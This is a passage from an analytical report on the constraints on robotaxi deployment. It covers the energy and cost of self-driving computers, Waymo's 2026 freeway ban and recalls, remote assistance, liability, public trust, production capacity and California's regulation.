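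| | Freeway at 100 km/h | Streets at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Driving energy | 3.6 kWh | 3.0 kWh |
| Self-driving system | 0.2 kWh | 0.5 kWh |
| Total | 3.8 kWh | 3.5 kWh |

The slower trip uses slightly less energy in total, even though the system's share nearly triples. The main drawback of a freeway ban is the extra 18 minutes per trip.

### Saving watts can cost memory speed

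A chip designer can save power by choosing slower memory, as Tesla reportedly did with its cancelled AI4.5, but the saving may be too small to matter for range. If fast GDDR6 memory uses 7.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to move each bit and low-power LPDDR5X uses 4.5, then at AI4's rate of 384 gigabytes a second, GDDR6 would draw 23 watts and LPDDR5X would draw 14. Over a 20-hour shift, the 9-watt difference would save 0.18 kWh, enough to drive a Cybercab about a mile.

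The low-power memory is also usually slower. If a model has to make several passes per decision, an extra mile of range doesn't justify the slower memory. Low-power memory makes more sense if the computer doesn't have enough cooling.

### One robotaxi on a 20-hour shift

The calculation below covers only the energy that the self-driving system uses, not the energy needed to move the car. It assumes that:

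- the taxi works 20 hours a day, every day of the year;
- it earns $16 an hour, or $117,000 a year, the American average implied by DIGITIMES' estimates;
- electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour;
- battery wear costs another 5 cents, based on a price of $104 per kilowatt-hour and a life of about 2,000 full cycles;
- the charger averages 100 kilowatts, and every minute of charging loses fares at the average rate.

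One kilowatt-hour takes 0.6 minutes to replace, which loses 16 cents in fares. Its full cost is therefore

15 + 5 + 16 = 36 cents.

| | 500 watts | 1 kilowatt | 2 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy per shift | 10 kWh | 20 kWh | 40 kWh |
| Extra charging per shift | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Lost fares per year | $584 | $1,168 | $2,336 |
| Electricity per year | $548 | $1,095 | $2,190 |
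| Battery wear per year | $182 | $365 | $730 |
| **Total per year** | **$1,314** | **$2,628** | **$5,256** |

A 1-kilowatt system costs the operator about 2 per cent of the taxi's fares. At the same 36 cents, replacing the second full computer with a 50-watt backup would save about $850 a year. Using a car as efficient as the Cybercab instead of the Ojai would save $4,600, though a two-seater can't carry every group that a van can.

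The cost jumps if the system's energy use forces the car to make an extra trip to the charger. The Ojai's 93 kWh battery can last the whole shift on one charge with a 1-kilowatt system, but not with a 2-kilowatt one, which raises the car's total use to 103 kWh. If the extra trip takes 20 minutes, the car loses about $1,900 a year in fares.

### A year's delay and a cap of 2,500 cars

The cost of a one-year approval delay depends heavily on whether the operator loses the fares or only receives them later. If the car is already built and its working life ends on a fixed date, for example because its computer will be obsolete, the operator loses $117,000 in fares but saves a year of cleaning, remote staff and other running costs. If those costs equal 70 per cent of fares, the net loss is about $35,000.

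If the company can wait to build the car, it still gets the car's full working life, starting a year later. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, five years of income at $35,000 a year is worth about $133,000 today. Starting a year later reduces that by 9 per cent, or $12,000. On the same basis, five years of running costs for the self-driving system come to about $5,000 at 500 watts, $10,000 at 1 kilowatt and $20,000 at 2 kilowatts. The delay therefore costs slightly more than running a 1-kilowatt system and less than running a 2-kilowatt one.

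A cap matters only to a company that wants to exceed it. Suppose a company could build 10,000 cars without manual controls in a year but may put only 2,500 on the road. The missing 7,500 cars would have earned

7,500 × $117,000 = $878 million

in a full year of service, or about $88,000 for each car the company planned. It would also have had to pay to build and run them. The sum assumes that fares stay the same with four times as many taxis, which is optimistic.

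The company could instead avoid the cap by fitting the required controls. At the $1,000 per car assumed earlier, the controls would cost less than a year of electricity, battery wear and charging for a 500-watt system. This option is far less attractive to a company that has already designed a car without controls and a factory to build it.

| Limit | Main assumption | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|
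| 1-kilowatt system | Five years of use | $10,000 |
| 2-kilowatt system | Five years of use | $20,000 |
| One-year delay | Fares lost for good | $117,000 in fares, or $35,000 after running costs |
| One-year delay | Working life postponed | $12,000 |
| Cap of 2,500 | 10,000 cars planned | $88,000 in fares per year |
| Cap of 2,500 | Company fits controls instead | $1,000 |

Lower fares can also change the ranking of these costs. DIGITIMES' estimates imply that a Chinese robotaxi earns only $22,000 a year in fares, or $3 an hour. With the other assumptions unchanged, a 1-kilowatt system costs about $1,700 a year, nearly 8 per cent of fares. Over five years, that cost has a present value of $6,400, compared with $2,300 for a one-year delay. A Chinese operator therefore has a stronger reason than an American one to save electricity, unless a delay leaves finished cars idle.

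The cost also depends on how fast and when the car charges. If the American taxi's charger averages only 25 kilowatts, a 1-kilowatt system costs about $6,100 a year, and its five-year cost rises to $23,000, nearly twice the cost of a one-year delay. If the car can do all its extra charging when nobody wants a ride, the yearly cost falls to about $1,500.

### A private car driven for an hour a day

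For a private owner, the price of the computer matters much more than its power draw. The car charges while parked, so the owner loses no fares. With the same prices for electricity and battery wear, the costs are:

| | 500 watts | 1 kilowatt | 2 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per day | 0.5 kWh | 1 kWh | 2 kWh |
| Cost per year | $37 | $73 | $146 |
| Cost over 12 years | $438 | $876 | $1,752 |

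If a 500-watt system costs $500 more than a 1-kilowatt one, a robotaxi operator recovers the difference in under five months, but a private owner would not recover it in 12 years. A carmaker that sells to private buyers therefore has little financial reason to pay for the more efficient system, except to protect range on long trips. Fitting a cheaper computer makes sense until the software needs more computing capacity than it has. A $1,000 replacement would then cost more than 12 years of electricity and battery wear for the 1-kilowatt system.

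In 2020, Liu and colleagues cited a price of about $300,000 for a Level 4 car, including nearly $200,000 for sensors, computers and communications. Prices have since fallen, but even $10,000 of equipment would cost over ten times as much as the electricity and battery wear over the car's life.

An approval delay mainly hurts the carmaker. If a carmaker charges $100 a month for self-driving, it loses $1,200 per subscriber when approval comes a year late, about 16 times the yearly cost of running a 1-kilowatt system. The owner can still drive the car in the meantime, but its computer is a year older when the software arrives.

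## Are other limits tighter than these three?

For Waymo, which has the largest American fleet in late 2026, the tightest limit is how its software handles unusual situations. Waymo had permits to drive on freeways and cars with enough battery to do so, but it stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide in November because the cars kept entering lanes closed for roadworks. Money, local preparation, liability, public trust and factory capacity also slow deployment, but mostly by raising costs.

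### Waymo's freeway ban

In six events beginning in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them and installed new software in June, according to its report to NHTSA. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and Waymo gradually resumed passenger rides from late July.

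The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9.

| Date in November | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo updates its software |
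| 9 | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones |
| 11 | California's DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 | The DMV announces the ban, and Waymo confirms a nationwide pause |
| 19 | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the November 9 entries came three days after an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". They may be the same event that the DMV dates to November 5, since both involved three cars.

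The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's corrections after May had not worked, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo must now show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timeline.

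California's order applies only within the state. Waymo chose to pause freeway operations in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, but it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), though other reports count 15 areas.

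One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. It still has no permanent remedy, so the cars stay off freeways. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and was in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

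### Would more computing have prevented it?

A faster computer would probably not have prevented most of these events. American road rules call for a tapered line of cones about 240 metres long when workers close one lane of a 65 mph road. A car at that speed takes about eight seconds to pass the cones, so cutting a tenth of a second from the computer's delay would make little difference.

Waymo told NHTSA that in the spring events its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or both. The first is a perception error, which a larger network might reduce. The second is an error in weighing dangers against each other, which can occur even when the car has detected every cone.

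Waymo's flood recall is a clearer case of a bad decision after successful detection. On faster roads, its cars could slow down without stopping after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In the company's school-bus recall, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA is investigating why most of the reported violations came after Waymo installed its fix.

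Waymo's June remedy combined new software with better handling of planned closures and more remote assistance, and it needed no new hardware. An accurate list of closed ramps might have been enough to prevent the Phoenix events. But the remedy failed within months, so it doesn't show that the existing computer is sufficient.

The best argument for the computing explanation is that nobody can write a rule for every odd situation. A larger model might infer that it should stay behind police cars weaving slowly across a freeway. Tesla has given up on unsupervised driving on HW3, which shows that an inadequate computer can be a hard limit for cars already sold. If Waymo returns to freeways with the same computers and stays out of closed lanes, that would be good evidence that its limit was software.

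Unreliable software is a hard limit wherever it makes driving unacceptably dangerous, because more money does not guarantee a fix by any particular date. Robotaxis currently face this limit on freeways and in some bad weather, though Waymo still runs thousands of cars on city streets. The same weakness restricts private cars much more, because their owners expect to use freeways and can't choose a city where the roadworks are easy.

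### Does anyone make a profit on a ride?

Waymo does not publish its profit per ride. Its parent company, Alphabet, includes Waymo's results in Other Bets, its division for newer businesses. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. A year earlier it had lost $1.43 billion, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026).

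Half a million rides a week is 6.5 million a quarter. If Waymo accounted for the division's whole loss, it would have lost about $315 per ride. But the division includes other companies, and Waymo also spends money on research and expanding to new cities, so this figure is a poor estimate of what it costs to carry one more passenger.

The table estimates the daily costs of one American robotaxi that gives 18 rides and drives 170 miles. The electricity use is the Ojai's, from the battery section. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to show which costs matter most.

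| Cost | Assumption | Dollars per day |
|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $100,000 over five years | 55 |
| Cleaning and depot | Three hours of work at $30, plus $30 for space | 120 |
| Repairs and insurance | 40 cents a mile | 68 |
| Remote assistants | One per 43 cars, 20 hours at $40 | 19 |
| Electricity | 83 kWh at 15 cents | 12 |
| **Total** | | **274** |

DIGITIMES' market estimate implies that the car earns $117,000 a year, or $320 a day. After costs, that leaves $46 a day, or about $2.60 a ride. This surplus would disappear if the car cost $184,000, or if cleaning and depot work cost 40 per cent more.

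Even at that margin, 4,000 cars would bring in only about $67 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Other Bets' annual loss at the current rate. Waymo needs either a much larger fleet or investors willing to wait. It raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Together, these sums would cover all of Other Bets' losses at that rate for about two and a half years.

In November 2025 the Chinese operator Pony.ai announced that its newest robotaxis in Guangzhou were covering their own costs, and Baidu made a similar claim for Wuhan. These "unit economics" calculations leave out most research and head-office spending, so a company can break even on each car and still lose money overall. Baidu says its RT6 robotaxi costs under $30,000, which helps explain how it could break even on low Chinese fares. Tesla has not published robotaxi profits separately from the rest of its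 business.

Cost is another limit, mainly for robotaxis. A private owner cleans and parks the car unpaid, but collects no fares to cover the cost of its sensors.

### How many people does a driverless fleet need?

Remote assistants usually advise a car without steering it. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one assistant per 43 cars. Pony.ai was aiming for one per 30 by the end of 2025.

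Routine help costs little per ride. Waymo's cars in California received 161,824 assists in the third quarter, less than one per car per day. If each took five minutes of a $40-an-hour assistant's time, the cost would average about 13 cents a ride. The actual cost is higher because a company also has to pay people to wait for calls.

Assistants can fall behind when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. The surge of requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Developing software that needs help less often is cheaper than hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year.

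Remote help is therefore a cost limit in normal conditions, though it can briefly stop part of a fleet in an emergency. A private Level 4 car that takes two trips a day and needs help as often as a Waymo would make about 29 requests a year. At five minutes each, these would cost about $100, slightly more than the yearly electricity and battery wear for a 1-kilowatt system. Private cars would also make many of their requests during the same rush hours.

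### Maps, weather and emergency services

Paoletto (2026) explains in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo prepares for a new city with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. It also relies on detailed maps that need updating. The company planned to expand to more than 20 cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. In mid-November it was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas.

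Some of this work also compensates for software that can't yet handle a situation. After the flooding fault, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary remedy, according to NHTSA. Stopping service during heavy rain lowers the risk, but the operator loses many more rides in a wet city than in a dry one. No large driverless fleet has a published record of working through a snowy winter.

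TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that Waymo's expansion is exposing unusual situations faster than its software can handle them. That fits the freeway events, but it doesn't justify staying small indefinitely, because a company also discovers such situations by driving more. Thirteen incursions without a reported injury are a fairly low-harm way to find a dangerous fault.

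Emergency services need a way to move the cars. California now requires companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also electronically request that the cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes. According to the California DMV, the restriction lasts for the whole incident, and a company whose cars break it can lose its permit.

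Local opposition can add delay even where a city doesn't issue the permits. Newsweek reported a crackdown on Waymo in San Diego in September, a month after the state approved paid service there.

Local preparation limits robotaxis mostly through its cost, since a company can repeat it city by city. Dangerous weather stops service while it lasts. Mapping is a larger problem for private cars, because the United States has about 4 million miles of public roads. Tesla tries to avoid this problem by relying much less on detailed maps, so its software has to work out more while driving.

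### Who pays after a crash?

One company usually operates a robotaxi and is responsible for its driving, so an injured person has an obvious defendant. California police can also cite the company for traffic violations. In *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company. He sees some merit in the argument that a public record of violations is enough to motivate the company, but thinks what matters is what happens afterwards.

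Liability is harder to assign for private cars, because the owner maintains the car while the manufacturer's software drives it. A manufacturer that accepted liability would have to include the expected cost in the price. Waymo has had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car driven 10,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about once every 150 years. If each crash cost $100,000 and the manufacturer paid regardless of fault, the cost would average $670 a year. At the rate Waymo estimates for human drivers, it would be about $3,800.

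A few liability cases could cost far more than the rest. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Spread over a million cars, that is $243 each, but an award that size could bankrupt a small manufacturer. Liability therefore limits deployment by adding cost for companies whose cars are safe and numerous enough to insure. It deters companies from selling private self-driving cars more than from running taxis, because the manufacturer remains exposed for as long as customers use its software.

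### Do people trust the cars?

An early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, found that only 13 per cent of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Yet passengers take more than half a million Waymo rides a week. A fleet of 4,000 cars can stay busy even if most people refuse to use it, but trust matters more for a product that has to appeal to ordinary car buyers.

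Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their limitations, including their use of remote human helpers. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about public attitudes, and he offered no measurement of how many more rides this openness would produce.

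Distrust alone is a cost limit, because a company can respond with lower fares or free trials. It can become a hard limit if a frightening incident leads a government to withdraw permission. A robotaxi company is more exposed to this than a carmaker whose customers can still drive the car themselves.

### Can factories build enough robotaxis?

Waymo's recall filings give a rough measure of how fast its fleet grows. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports 3,791 cars in the May recall and 4,488 in the November recall. That is 697 more in 28 weeks, or about 25 a week. Reaching 20,000 by the end of 2027 would require adding about 267 a week, more than ten times that rate. The interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 would require nearly 600 a week and looks unachievable.

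Waymo probably has enough basic vehicles. CleanTechnica reported that it had imported 3,200 Zeekr vans, several times the number it added to the recalled fleet between May and November. Waymo still has to fit and test its equipment, obtain permission and prepare depots before a van can carry paying passengers. It also plans to launch a fleet of Toyota bZ4X cars in 2027, which would give it another supplier.

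Factory capacity is a hard limit for a few months or years, because even a rich company needs time to open a production line. Over a longer period, the limit is the cost of adding capacity. The world's carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so 1.53 million robotaxis by 2036 would be a small share of their output. Private cars need no separate factories if carmakers install the equipment on existing lines, but they still need enough chips and memory.

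### How strong is the case for regulation?

The best American evidence that rules are the main limit is Waymo's expansion within California. On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, and the use of the Ojai van (Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*). Waymo still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission before it could charge for rides there. It applied on January 28, filed a supplement on May 15 and received approval on August 14 (CPUC 2026).

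Waymo therefore waited nearly nine months after the first approval, including more than two months before it applied for the second. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the company had planned to take its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, so the wait for approval probably delayed that launch by only a month or two. The wait may have mattered more for the Ojai, if finished vans stood idle.

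Few companies get far enough to need that second approval. An analysis for the California State Assembly found that 36 companies had permits to test with a human driver, down from a peak of 58. Only six had received permits to test without one, and Waymo was the only self-driving company it named as having a deployment permit. Many of the others have yet to show that their cars can drive alone, which may explain the small numbers better than strict rules do, since Waymo has met those rules.

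The freeway ban is weaker evidence that regulation is what limits deployment. California made the pause compulsory, but Waymo also stopped in states that had not ordered it to. In May, Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a closure. Even if California lifted its ban, Waymo would still have no permanent remedy for the fault.
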